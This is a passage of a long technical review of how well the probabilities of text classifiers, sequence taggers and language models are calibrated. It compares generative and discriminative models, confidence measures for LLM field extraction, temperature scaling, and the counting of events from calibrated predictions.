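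The proof assumes a large dataset and normally distributed features, but word indicators are not normally distributed. Bai and colleagues found the same overconfidence in experiments that did not meet these assumptions. Regularisation generally reduces the overconfidence by shrinking the weights, but they note that the best regularisation strength for accuracy may not be the best for calibration.

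The gap shrinks as n grows, so a discriminative model with enough data should be better calibrated than a naive Bayes model that counts evidence twice. With little data, we can't tell from theory alone which error is larger.

### Comparisons on other kinds of data

In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition and medical prediction but no text classification. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and drew calibration curves with ten equal-width bins, using test sets of 4,366 to 35,222 cases.

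Naive Bayes pushed its predictions towards 0 and 1, and its curves had the shape that double counting produces. Logistic regression was well calibrated without correction, and correcting its probabilities did not help on most problems. For each method and problem, the published curves show the model with the best calibration before or after correction, so an ordinary model could be less well calibrated.

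In the same experiments, some methods that don't model the inputs were also badly calibrated. Boosted decision trees and support vector machines gave predictions that were too cautious and bunched in the middle of the scale. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana associate this with maximising the margin between the classes. The good calibration of logistic regression therefore seems to depend on its likelihood training, which these methods don't share.

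### Predicting happy tweets

Nguyen and O'Connor tested naive Bayes and logistic regression on predicting whether a tweet originally contained the smiley ":)". They labelled a tweet "happy" if it contained the smiley, which they then deleted from the text, and gave all other tweets the opposite label. The models' only input was which words were present in the tweet. The training tweets came from January to April 2014, the development tweets from the rest of 2014, and the test tweets from January to April 2015. Each set had 100,000 tweets, half of them labelled happy.

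Naive Bayes and logistic regression can represent the same set of label probabilities. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* points out that training a naive Bayes model to maximise the probability of the labels given the text would turn it into logistic regression. The difference in calibration therefore comes from how the models are trained, including how strongly each is smoothed or regularised.

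| Model | RMS calibration error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.105 | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.041 | 72.9% |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted happy tweets that were correct with the share of happy tweets that the model found. Naive Bayes was slightly better at choosing labels, but its calibration error was more than twice as large. Chance can't explain the difference, because with 20 bins of 5,000 tweets, chance alone would give a calibrated model an RMS error of at most 0.007.

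Both models gave probabilities that were too low at the low end and too high at the high end, and naive Bayes had the larger errors. This agrees with the double-counting explanation. Tweets are short, so by Bennett's argument naive Bayes might be even worse calibrated on full-length articles. The errors of logistic regression could come from overfitting or from changes in word use during the year between the training and test tweets. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

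The even split between labels also limits how well the calibration errors generalize to data with a different split. Suppose only 5% of the tweets in an ordinary stream contain a smiley, and the tweets in each class are otherwise the same. A tweet whose correct probability of containing a smiley is 0.75 in the balanced data would then have a probability of about 0.14 in the stream. Both models' probabilities would need to be adjusted for the new base rate before use.

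### Tagging parts of speech

The second experiment compared an HMM with a CRF on *Wall Street Journal* articles. Nguyen and O'Connor gave the CRF only the two kinds of information that an HMM uses, word-tag pairs and combinations of neighbouring tags. They trained the HMM on 11,772 sentences but the CRF on only 3,000, so that both models had the same accuracy of about 88.7%.

Over all 47 tags, the HMM was very underconfident and the CRF was overconfident, although these descriptions can fit only part of each curve because the tags are pooled. The CRF had the lower overall error. It was also better calibrated on 39 of the 47 tags, and the two were about equal on singular nouns. If the models were equally good and the tags independent, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 8 would occur by chance about once in 180,000 comparisons. The tags aren't independent, and each tag's error comes from only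 six bins, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the CRF's advantage. The advantage was less consistent for pairs of neighbouring tags, where the HMM was better calibrated on 29 of 100.

The HMM's underconfidence is less surprising than it may seem after the results for naive Bayes, because an HMM of this kind has little opportunity to count evidence twice within a word. Its only clue at each position is the word itself. It would have more opportunity if it treated the word's suffix and capitalisation as additional independent clues.

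One possible cause of the underconfidence is smoothing, which keeps the HMM from giving zero probability to combinations missing from the training data. Nguyen and O'Connor added one imaginary occurrence of every word with every tag. Suppose the vocabulary has 20,000 words, the noun tag covers 30,000 training words, and a rare tag covers 100. If a word occurs three times, always as a noun, its smoothed probability is 4/50,000 given the noun tag and 1/20,100 given the rare tag. The first is only about 1.6 times the second, whereas without smoothing the second would be zero. The neighbouring tags may still make a noun more likely, but smoothing leaves too much probability on unlikely alternatives. The paper does not test this explanation.

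### How far do these two experiments generalise?

Matching the accuracy of the two taggers prevents the better tagger from looking better calibrated just because it makes fewer errors. But the CRF then had only about a quarter as much training data as the HMM. By the d/n result for logistic regression, less data should make a discriminative model more overconfident. If the number of features stayed the same, a quarter of the data would roughly quadruple the gap. The increase would be smaller than that because 3,000 sentences also contain fewer distinct words, and so produce fewer features.

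The CRF's lower calibration error is more impressive because it was trained on fewer sentences, but this also makes the direction of its error less informative. With all 11,772 sentences, the CRF might have been much less overconfident, and probably more accurate too. The experiment does not compare the taggers on equal amounts of training data, which is the comparison someone with a fixed amount of labelled text would want.

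The choice of settings could matter as much as the type of model. Nguyen and O'Connor chose the smoothing and regularisation strengths that gave the best F1 score for tweets and the best accuracy for tags. These measures depend little on how extreme the probabilities are. Doubling all of a CRF's weights leaves its most probable tagging unchanged, but squares the odds between any two taggings. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* reports that accuracy often changes little when σ², which sets the regularisation strength, varies by a factor of up to 10. Two equally accurate settings can therefore have quite different calibration errors, and tuning for accuracy doesn't favour the better calibrated one.

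Both taggers were also weak by modern standards, mislabeling more than 11% of words. A normal CRF uses overlapping clues such as suffixes, capital letters and nearby words, and its training can account for the overlap. A generative model that treated the same clues as independent would count some evidence twice. The restricted comparison may therefore understate the advantage of discriminative models in practice.

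Each experiment compares one generative model with one discriminative model on one English dataset. The results are good evidence about these four models as trained, but two pairs are too few to establish a rule for all generative and discriminative models.

### Neural networks that model text

Double counting comes from treating words as independent, which a generative model doesn't have to do. A neural language model can predict each word from the label and all the previous words, so that the probability of a text is

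$$P(x\mid y)=\prod_t P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)$$

If "Kong" always follows "Hong", its probability after "Hong" is 1 under both labels, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of "business" stays at 0.75.

However, small errors can build up over a long text. Suppose a model's likelihood ratio is 1% too high for each of 300 tokens. Together, these errors multiply the odds by 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20, so a label that should have a probability of 0.50 gets 0.95. A discriminative classifier doesn't have this particular problem because it produces its label probability in one step.

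In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of classifying text with transformers. They used nine English datasets, including film reviews, news and tweets. They trained every model from scratch to exclude the effects of pretraining, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. The models had 1, 6 or 12 layers, and the training sets ranged from 128 examples to the full dataset.

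The discriminative model was an encoder that reads the text and outputs a probability for each label. The fully generative autoregressive model reads the text once per candidate label and calculates how probable the text is given that label. The masked model learns to fill in hidden words, including the label in a sentence such as "The label is ___". Kasa and colleagues call it "pseudo-generative" because it only approximates a joint model of text and labels. They also trained a diffusion model but could not test its calibration because it output only the chosen label, without probabilities.

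Their main calibration results are for 12-layer models on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive. The encoder was well calibrated at every training-set size. The masked model reached similar calibration only with a lot of data. With enough data, it also had the best F1 scores across the nine datasets, so calibration was then no reason to prefer the encoder.

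The encoder's good calibration with little data may be less useful than it sounds. The autoregressive and diffusion models classified the text better in the same setting. On SST-5, a classifier that ignored the text and always predicted the training set's label frequencies would give its first choice a probability of 27.2% and be right on 25.3% of the test sentences, so its ECE would be only about 0.02. An encoder that has learned little from 128 examples could look well calibrated for the same reason.

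The test set also has only 1,101 sentences. If the evaluation used 15 equal-count bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with probabilities near 0.5 would have an average ECE of almost 0.05 by chance, so small differences between the calibration curves of good models are weak evidence that one is better calibrated than another.

Among the generative approaches, Kasa and colleagues recommend the autoregressive model, which relies on Bayes' rule, when labelled data is scarce and calibrated probabilities are essential. With 12 layers and little data, it was better calibrated on seven of the nine datasets than a variant that puts the label after the text. The variant predicts the label directly from the text, much as a discriminative model does, but it is also trained to predict the words.

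Uneven labels complicate the comparison. Kasa and colleagues describe the autoregressive classifier as choosing the label under which the text is most probable, without multiplying by the label's frequency. This treats all labels as equally common, but 66% of the test tweets in their financial dataset have the same label. If the calibration test used probabilities calculated this way, part of the error on such data would come from the missing base rate rather than the model of the text.

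As the number of layers increased, the calibration errors stayed flat or rose, even when classification improved. These results cover networks trained from scratch, and pretrained language models may behave differently.

*Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (Rahaman, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a second comparison from the same year, studies LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, and "calibration" in the paper's subtitle means choosing the range of values that those bits cover. The study reports accuracy but doesn't compare predicted probabilities with label frequencies, so it doesn't measure calibration in the sense used here.

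Generative and discriminative models can be similarly accurate. On news topics, the generative LSTM scored 88.95% and the discriminative one 89.51%; on Wikipedia topics, they scored 95.93% and 97.62%. When Rahaman and colleagues set the ranges using randomly chosen texts, the generative model's accuracy began to fall noticeably below 6 bits, while the discriminative model's stayed largely stable until 3 bits. This would fit the idea that small errors accumulate when a model multiplies probabilities over a whole text, but it doesn't show which model's probabilities were more reliable.

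### The size and the direction of the error

The evidence suggests that discriminative models trained by maximum likelihood have smaller calibration errors than generative ones. Logistic regression had less than half the error of naive Bayes on tweets, and the CRF was better calibrated than the HMM on most tags despite having less training data. The transformer results on SST-5 also favour discriminative models, though the masked model is not fully generative and the difference disappeared with enough data. The evidence that generative models are worse calibrated is strongest for those that treat overlapping clues as independent, and much weaker for neural models that don't.

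There is no similar rule for the direction of miscalibration. Naive Bayes was too extreme and the HMM too cautious, although both are generative. Among the discriminative models, logistic regression and the CRF were too extreme, but boosted trees and support vector machines were too cautious.

The right correction depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Halving the log-odds would undo the doubled evidence in the earlier table, turning 0.90 back into 0.75. The same correction would move the HMM's probabilities, which are already too close to 0.5, even closer to it. A tester therefore needs the model's own calibration curve to choose a correction, whether the model is generative or discriminative.

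## How well calibrated are today's neural taggers and language models?

An HMM or a CRF defines a probability for every tag, and the tester only has to compute it. Many current systems write their answers as text, so the tester first has to decide what to use as q. In one experiment described below, the same model's answers had an ECE of 0.12 or 0.53, depending on how the researchers calculated its confidence.

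### Where the confidence comes from

Of today's models, encoders such as BERT are the most similar to the older taggers. An encoder reads the whole sentence and scores every label for every token, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. To get one probability for a name of several words, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?*, multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, average them over its words. GLiNER, a family of small encoders for finding names, doesn't need to combine probabilities because it scores how well a whole stretch of text matches a type such as "person".

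Language models that write text give each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If the model lists names, the tester can combine the probabilities of the tokens in each name.

Two other methods work without access to token probabilities. The tester can run the model several times with random sampling and use the share of runs that contain the answer, although five runs allow only six values of q. The tester can also prompt the model to rate its confidence. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) gives prompts that request a score from 0 to 100 for each extracted field, or one of five phrases from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect". The tester has to assign each phrase a number. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, count "Slightly confident" as 40% and "Very confident" as 80%.

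### One date in four tokens

Suppose a model reads an invoice and writes the date as "14 March 2026". It gives the tokens "14", "March", "20" and "26" probabilities of 0.70, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.98. The output also contains 12 tokens of brackets, quotation marks and field names, each with a probability of almost 1.

| Way of combining the probabilities | Date tokens only | All 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
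| Product | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Only the product is the model's probability of writing this date, because each factor is conditional on the tokens before it. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability, the same length correction that Jagannatha and Yu applied to whole sentences. It isn't the probability of any event. If the product is calibrated, dates like this one are right 61% of the time, and the arithmetic mean will look overconfident by 28 percentage points. But the product may be miscalibrated too, so the tester has to check it against labelled data.

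The formatting tokens raise both means but don't make the date more likely to be right. Zheng and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model they had trained to list names in JSON format. On tweets, the geometric mean over the whole output averaged more than 0.9 even for wrong answers.

Including more tokens can also lower the measured error. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, measured a model's calibration on school mathematics problems, using geometric means and 15 equal-width bins. The same solutions had an ECE of 0.100 over all generated tokens but 0.179 over the tokens of the final answer. Once the working is written, the model may assign high probability to the final answer's tokens even if the working is wrong.

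### Alternative spellings and forced formats

The model might also give "March 14, 2026" a probability of 0.25 and "2026-03-14" a probability of 0.10. If the grader accepts all three spellings, q for the date should be 0.61 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.96. Comparing only 0.61 with the grader's verdict would make a calibrated model look underconfident. For multiple-choice questions, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "A", "a" and "A)".

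Software can also force the model to use one spelling. According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), at each step the software blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the others. The resulting q is conditional on the format and can differ from the q we get by rescaling the probabilities of complete answers.

For example, suppose a classifier has to answer "neutral", "very positive" or "very negative". Without constraints on its output, the model starts with "neutral" 20% of the time and with "very" 50% of the time. After "very", it usually writes "good", and writes "positive" only 8% of the time and "negative" 2%.

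| Label | Before rescaling | Complete labels rescaled | Rescaled at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Very positive | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Very negative | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The two methods choose different labels. Rescaling at each token makes the model choose "very" before accounting for the low probability of both permitted continuations. Such reversals seem uncommon in practice, since Cook and Song found that the scoring method rarely had a significant effect on accuracy.

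A forced format can also push the model into a wrong answer. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that would write "89,000" but may write "890000" if the format forbids the comma. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the average token probability was 0.393 under a forced format and 0.527 when the model first wrote a draft without format constraints. These averages don't show which probabilities are better calibrated.

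### Ranking is a separate quality

Nitesh Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested how well several confidence measures distinguish right from wrong values that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had extracted from invoices. GPT-4o extracted 73.4% of the 267 test fields correctly. The average token log-probability had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.705, which means that a randomly chosen right field has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 70.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

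An AUC measures only ranking. Halving every confidence would leave it at 0.705 but completely change the calibration. Conversely, a system that gave every field a confidence of 73.4% would be calibrated on this test set and have an AUC of 0.5. The invoice study measured calibration separately, with ten equal-width bins:

| Source of confidence | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
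| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Trained classifier with 40 inputs | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| The same classifier, corrected by isotonic regression | 0.926 | 0.034 |

The log-probabilities did little better than giving every field a confidence of 100%, which would have had an ECE of 0.266 and given no information about which fields to doubt. The agreement among samples was much better calibrated, but its ECE of 0.075 is still above the 0.02 to 0.04 that chance would typically produce with so few fields. The classifier, whose inputs included the legibility of the scanned text, ranked the fields best, but its confidence needed correction before anyone could read it as a probability. Nitesh Kumar attributes the weakness of token probabilities to badly scanned text, because a model that copies it can give high probabilities to the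 wrong characters.

Zheng and colleagues found the same mismatch between ranking and calibration when they used Qwen2.5-0.5B to find names in company filings. They used 15 equal-width bins and about 300 sentences from each source of text. The geometric mean over the whole output had the highest AUC, 0.839, but an ECE of 0.512. The arithmetic mean had a slightly worse ECE of 0.531. Agreement among five samples had an AUC of only 0.690 but a much lower ECE of 0.116. On news and tweets, where the model made more errors, agreement was still the best calibrated overall, but the names with the most agreement were no longer the most reliable.

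Their BERT tagger, trained on filings, shows how ECE alone can hide a failure. Its ECE was 0.102 on filings and 0.074 on tweets, so it seemed slightly better calibrated on tweets. Yet its F1 score fell from 70.3% to 24.1% and its AUC from 0.922 to 0.615. Its average confidence dropped along with its accuracy, but its confidence hardly distinguished the right names from the wrong ones.

### GLiNER and temperature scaling

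*On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) tested three sizes of GLiNER, without further training, on 300 sentences of news, 300 sentences of informal online text and 93 long articles. It measured calibration by whether each name the model found was correct, which in the study's accuracy scores meant that the boundaries and type matched exactly. All three models were overconfident on all three collections, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.47. The paper doesn't give the number or type of bins, but binning noise can't explain errors this large, since the collections contain 462 to 1,760 annotated names.

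The three models ranked names well, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.86. The medium-sized GLiNER had the highest AUC on both the online text and the long articles, but also the worst calibration on both. A user could rely on it to put doubtful names at the bottom of a list, but not to estimate how many names in the list are wrong.

Chaganti corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, this divides the log-odds:

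$$\log\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. Practitioners usually choose the T that maximises the likelihood of the labels on held-out data. Since T is the only number to learn, a few hundred labelled examples can be enough. The correction doesn't change the order of yes-or-no probabilities, and it never changes which of several labels is the most probable.

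Temperature scaling lowered GLiNER's ECEs to between 0.09 and 0.28, roughly half their original values. Chaganti doesn't say whether the data used to choose T were separate from the test data, so these values may be slightly too low. The remaining errors are large, possibly because no positive T can move a probability across 0.5. For example, if names with a score of 0.6 are right only 30% of the time, temperature scaling can't lower their scores to 0.3.

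Temperature scaling helped less in earlier experiments. Hashimoto and colleagues trained a multilingual encoder to find names in six genres of English, with 780 to 2,211 test sentences in each. The encoder's ECE ranged from 0.115 on broadcast news to 0.312 on telephone conversations. Temperature scaling reduced these values to 0.113 and 0.280, but raised the ECE on web text from 0.289 to 0.297. They chose the temperature T using the loss on the development set. If that loss covered every token, words outside names probably dominated it, and the best T for those words may not be the best for whole names. Training on extra sentences in which a language model had replaced the names worked better, with an ECE of 0.257 on telephone conversations.

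### Matching records, and the findings from 2020

Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, report much lower errors. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to decide whether two records describe the same product, research paper, song or company. The ECE ranged from 0.004 to 0.055 across six datasets with 109 to 22,503 test pairs. They set the number of bins to the square root of the dataset's size, or about 10 bins for the smallest test set and 150 for the largest.

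These low values partly reflect how easy the decisions were. On 1,916 pairs of products, RoBERTa's F1 score of 90.8% implies about 38 errors, or 2.0% of pairs. If it had made the same decisions but given every pair a probability of exactly 0 or 1, its ECE would have been 0.020. Its actual ECE was 0.019, so its probabilities were hardly better calibrated than yes-or-no answers. For research papers, the same calculation gives 0.004, which is also the measured value. On companies, RoBERTa made more errors, and its probabilities contained useful information about them. Its ECE there was 0.055, compared with roughly 0.09 for yes-or-no answers.

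Kamsteeg and colleagues were puzzled that the ECE for songs was about 0.04 even though the F1 score was above 90%. The test set had only 109 pairs, so one extra error changes the error rate by almost a percentage point, and chance could account for much of the ECE.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on products by 24%, to 0.015, but raised the RMS calibration error from 0.056 to 0.063. The researchers had chosen the temperature to minimise the ECE, which is dominated by the many predictions near 0 and 1. The new temperature narrowed the calibration gaps for those predictions but widened them elsewhere.

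These experiments follow work from 2020, when Desai and Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. Kamsteeg and colleagues report that both models were better calibrated than the image classifiers of 2017 but could still be improved, and that temperature scaling helped. Those findings apply to encoders that choose from a short, fixed list of labels, so they are relevant to RoBERTa matching records but don't show how to calculate q for a date that a language model writes in four tokens. The much larger error that Jagannatha and Yu found for BERT, also in 2020, was for whole sentences.

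### Newer language models

Few studies test current commercial models on extraction, and those that do may not use the model's own probabilities. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) tested values that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had extracted from business documents. A small trained network calculated the confidence in each value, using inputs from a second model, which looked for the value on the page, and from a comparison with the scanned text.

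The ECE was 0.031 for Gemini's values and 0.044 for Claude's on 15,291 fields from documents like those used for training. It rose to 0.193 for Gemini and 0.156 for Claude on 6,229 fields from a new type of form, and was 0.354 and 0.125 on 501 fields from another new type. The main text doesn't give the number of bins, but binning is unlikely to explain the sixfold increase in Gemini's ECE between the first two test sets.

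The error on the 501 fields was mostly underconfidence. Gemini got 86% of them right, compared with 60% of the fields in the original documents. The network gave 49% of the 501 fields a confidence of at least 0.5, and 95% of those were right, so about 78% of the rest were right too. A human asked to check all the fields with a confidence below 0.5 would mostly be checking correct values.

The study's lowest ECE, 0.006, is less impressive than it looks, and Harikrishnan and colleagues describe it as a trap. It was calculated from the probabilities an early version of the second model gave for having found the right place on the page. The model found the right place for only 1.9% of the fields on the first new type of form, so giving nearly every field a very low probability was enough for a good score.

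Cook and Song compared methods of estimating confidence in text classification on 11 open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Without task-specific training, the models assigned each text one label from a set of 3 to 151. Confidence that the models stated in words was the best calibrated overall, but it was significantly worse at ranking. Methods based on token probabilities had average AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and sampling. The best combinations of model and method were about as accurate as a commercial classifier trained to give calibrated probabilities, but generally less well calibrated.

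Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on how hard the task is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. They planned the analysis in advance, which left less room to select favourable results. They didn't test tagging or extraction, but if the same pattern holds there, a single correction would be unreliable for a system that handles both clear and badly scanned documents.

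### Calibration over the whole vocabulary

A language model's token probabilities can be well calibrated in a different sense, where tokens given a probability of 10% come next in ordinary text 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues measure this with Full-ECE, an error score pooled over every token in the vocabulary. Using ten equal-width bins, they found that the Full-ECE of the seven-billion-parameter Baichuan-2 model fell steadily during training.

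This improvement is unsurprising because training on ordinary text rewards good predictions of the next token. But Full-ECE only measures how closely the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next in the text. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model's probabilities are calibrated for whether a statement is true or whether an extracted field, such as a date, matches the invoice.

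Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, can also undo some of its calibration. Most systems that extract fields use an instruction-tuned model. Moore and colleagues compared the original and tuned versions of open models with up to 13 billion parameters, using the monotonic sweep to choose the number of bins. On about 420 general-knowledge questions with four possible answers, the tuned versions were significantly worse calibrated by many of the measures of confidence. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, some measures improved with tuning, so the effect depends on the task.

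### Can these scores be compared?

The ECEs in the following table range from 0.004 to 0.47, but they don't form a ranking of systems:

| Study and system | Event tested | Test data | Bins | ECE before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaganti, GLiNER | A name found is right | 300 sentences, 300 sentences, 93 articles | Not stated | 0.24–0.47 |
| Zheng and colleagues, BERT | A name found is right | About 300 sentences per source | 15 equal-width | 0.07–0.10 |
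| Nitesh Kumar, GPT-4o | An extracted field is right | 267 fields | 10 equal-width | 0.075–0.245 |
| Harikrishnan and colleagues, network for Gemini's values | An extracted field is right | 501 to 15,291 fields | Not in main text | 0.031–0.354 |
| Kamsteeg and colleagues, RoBERTa | Two records match | 109 to 22,503 pairs | Square root of dataset size | 0.004–0.055 |

The most reliable comparisons are within a row, such as GLiNER before and after temperature scaling, or GPT-4o's token probabilities against its sampled answers. Even the first two rows, which cover the same kind of event, differ in their texts and training. Zheng and colleagues trained their BERT tagger on filings, while GLiNER was not trained on any of the collections used to test it. The record-matching scores are lowest partly because most pairs clearly don't match.

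The first two rows also leave out every name that the systems missed. If GLiNER misses a name, that name has no prediction-label pair and can't affect the ECE. Nguyen and O'Connor's test covered all 47 tags for every word, so a correct tag with a probability of 0.01 still counted. A comparable test of a language model would need its probability for every candidate name in the text, including the ones it didn't output.

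## What can calibrated probabilities be used for, and when do they mislead?

Calibrated probabilities are useful for counting. Suppose a classifier gives 200 articles a 90% probability of reporting an attack and another 1,000 articles a 10% probability. If it is calibrated on this collection, about 180 of the first group and 100 of the second report one, for a total of 280. Counting only the articles above 50% would give 200. In general, the expected number of true events is the sum of the predictions:

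$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i y_i\Big]=\sum_i q_i$$

The sum of the predicted probabilities gives the right total for a whole collection as long as the average prediction matches the overall label frequency. With full calibration, the sum is also right on average for any part of the collection selected by q, such as all the articles with q above 0.9.

### The spread of a total

Even when probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the actual total can be far from the expected total. For example, if 100 events each have a calibrated probability of 0.5, the expected number of true events is 50. If the events are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(100 × 0.25) = 5. If they are all true together or all false together, the total is either 0 or 100, and the standard deviation is 50.

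The variance of a total has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i y_i\Big)=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j)$$

Calibration determines the first part but not the second, so calibrated probabilities for individual events don't guarantee a calibrated range for their total. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between every two of the 100 events raises the standard deviation from 5 to 12.2. Correlation also limits how much a larger collection helps. Going from 100 to 10,000 events reduces the standard deviation of the proportion from 5 percentage points to 0.5 if the events are independent, but only from 12.2 to 11.2 with the same correlation of 0.05.

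### Counting attacks in the news

Nguyen and O'Connor used their coreference sampler, whose probabilities for pairs of mentions were well calibrated, to count how many news articles in each quarter described a particular country as attacking someone. They used 193,403 *New York Times* articles on world news from 1987 to 2007. Coreference matters because an article may mention "Russian troops" in one sentence and report that "they attacked" in another.

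Nguyen and O'Connor counted an article for a country if one cluster of mentions named that country, as in "American forces", named no other country, and included a mention that was the subject or agent of the verb "attack". They drew 100 clusterings of every article, applied this rule to each, and totaled the qualifying articles in each of the 100 draws. The mean of the totals was the estimate for the quarter, and 1.96 standard deviations on either side gave a 95% interval.

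Suppose a quarter has ten articles, and each meets the conditions in half of the samples. The estimate would be 5, with an interval of about 1.9 to 8.1. Using only the single best clustering would give one number with no range. For the United States between 1993 and 1996, the estimates moved between one and five articles a quarter, but the intervals were too wide to show whether the changes were real.

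Nguyen and O'Connor also compared NATO with Yugoslavia, which were at war in 1999. The single best clusterings would have indicated that the newspaper reported more attacks by one side, but the two intervals for mid-1999 overlap heavily, so the coreference system's output did not establish a difference. A more direct comparison would subtract one count from the other within each of the 100 samples, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. For example, if independent counts of 20 and 29 each have a standard deviation of 3, their intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is about 0.7 to 17.3.

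The intervals cover only one source of error. Nguyen and O'Connor treated the part-of-speech tags and the parses, which identify the subject of each verb, as certain. The rule also ignored whether an attack took place. One article from late 1990 counted towards Iraq's total in half of the samples because of a sentence about fears that "Mr. Hussein might attack Saudi Arabia". The samples differed on whether "Mr. Hussein" was the "President Saddam Hussein of Iraq" mentioned earlier. Resolving this correctly would have made the article count in more samples, even though the sentence doesn't report an attack.

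The sampler accounts for dependence within an article by drawing a whole clustering at once, but it treats different articles as independent. If it makes the same mistake about a country's leader in every article from a quarter, the whole interval for that quarter will be too high or too low. The articles had no labels, so Nguyen and O'Connor couldn't check how often the intervals contained the true count.

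### How often do such intervals contain the truth?

Keith and O'Connor (2018), in *Uncertainty-aware generative models for inferring document class prevalence*, ran this check on a simpler task. They trained a logistic regression on 2,000 Yelp reviews and used it to estimate the share of positive reviews for each of 500 businesses with at least 200 reviews. Adding up the probabilities gave an average error of 4.9 percentage points. They calculated 90% intervals by treating the labels as independent, which keeps only the first part of the variance. These intervals contained the true share for only 28% of the businesses.

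The intervals were only 4.4 points wide on average, which is less than the size of a typical error. They were narrower, and wrong more often, for businesses with more reviews. Reviews of one restaurant mention the same dishes and staff, so a classifier that misclassifies one can easily misclassify many. The study did not measure calibration, but even if a classifier is calibrated over all 500 businesses, its probabilities can be too high for some and too low for others.

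### Sampling parses

Sampling can also carry a parser's uncertainty into later steps. Keith, Blodgett and O'Connor (2018), in *Monte Carlo Syntax Marginals for Exploring and Using Dependency Parses*, used a parser that builds a tree through a series of small decisions and normally takes the most probable option at each one. They instead drew each decision at random according to the parser's probabilities, and repeated this 100 times per sentence. For "She saw the man with a telescope", 72% of the samples attached the telescope to "saw" and 28% to "man", whereas the ordinary parser would output only one of these readings.

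They tested these probabilities with equal-count bins of at least 5,000 predictions and found them slightly overconfident. In one bin, links between two words had an average predicted probability of about 60% but were correct 52.8% of the time, though this bin was wide, covering predictions from 42% to 78%. Chains of several links were worse calibrated.

Part of the overconfidence comes from which links the test included. Every word has exactly one governor in each sampled tree, so the probabilities of all the sampled links add up to the number of words. But 6.4% of the correct links never appeared in any sample, and the test left them out. The probabilities of the links that did appear therefore add up to more than the number of correct links among them, by 6.4% of the number of words. Many of the missing links reflected different annotation conventions rather than parsing errors.

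The probabilities let a user choose between a short, reliable list and a longer, more complete one. Links that appeared in all 100 samples were correct 96.9% of the time but covered only 31.7% of the correct links. Accepting every link that appeared at least once raised the coverage to 93.6%. This choice depends only on how the probabilities rank the links. If the probabilities are also calibrated, the user can predict how reliable a list will be, because the expected share of correct links is the average of their probabilities.

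Keith and colleagues also searched news articles for people killed by police. For each sentence, q was the share of sampled parses in which a police officer was the agent of a killing and the named person was the victim. They combined the sentences about a person with the "noisy-or" formula:

$$P(\text{killed by police})=1-\prod_s(1-q_s)$$

The formula assumes that the sentences are independent evidence. Three sentences, each with q = 0.3, give a combined probability of 0.66. If all three are copies of the same agency report, the parser will probably misread all of them or none, and the combined probability should stay near 0.3. The calibration test covered links and chains of links, not these combined probabilities.

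With ten or more samples, the method was slightly better than the ordinary parser at identifying the 258 known victims among 24,550 names. It also found several victims for whom only one sentence matched, and in only one of its 100 parses. A long list with many false entries may still be useful to people who maintain a database of such deaths, since they already read articles by hand.

### Groups with opposite errors

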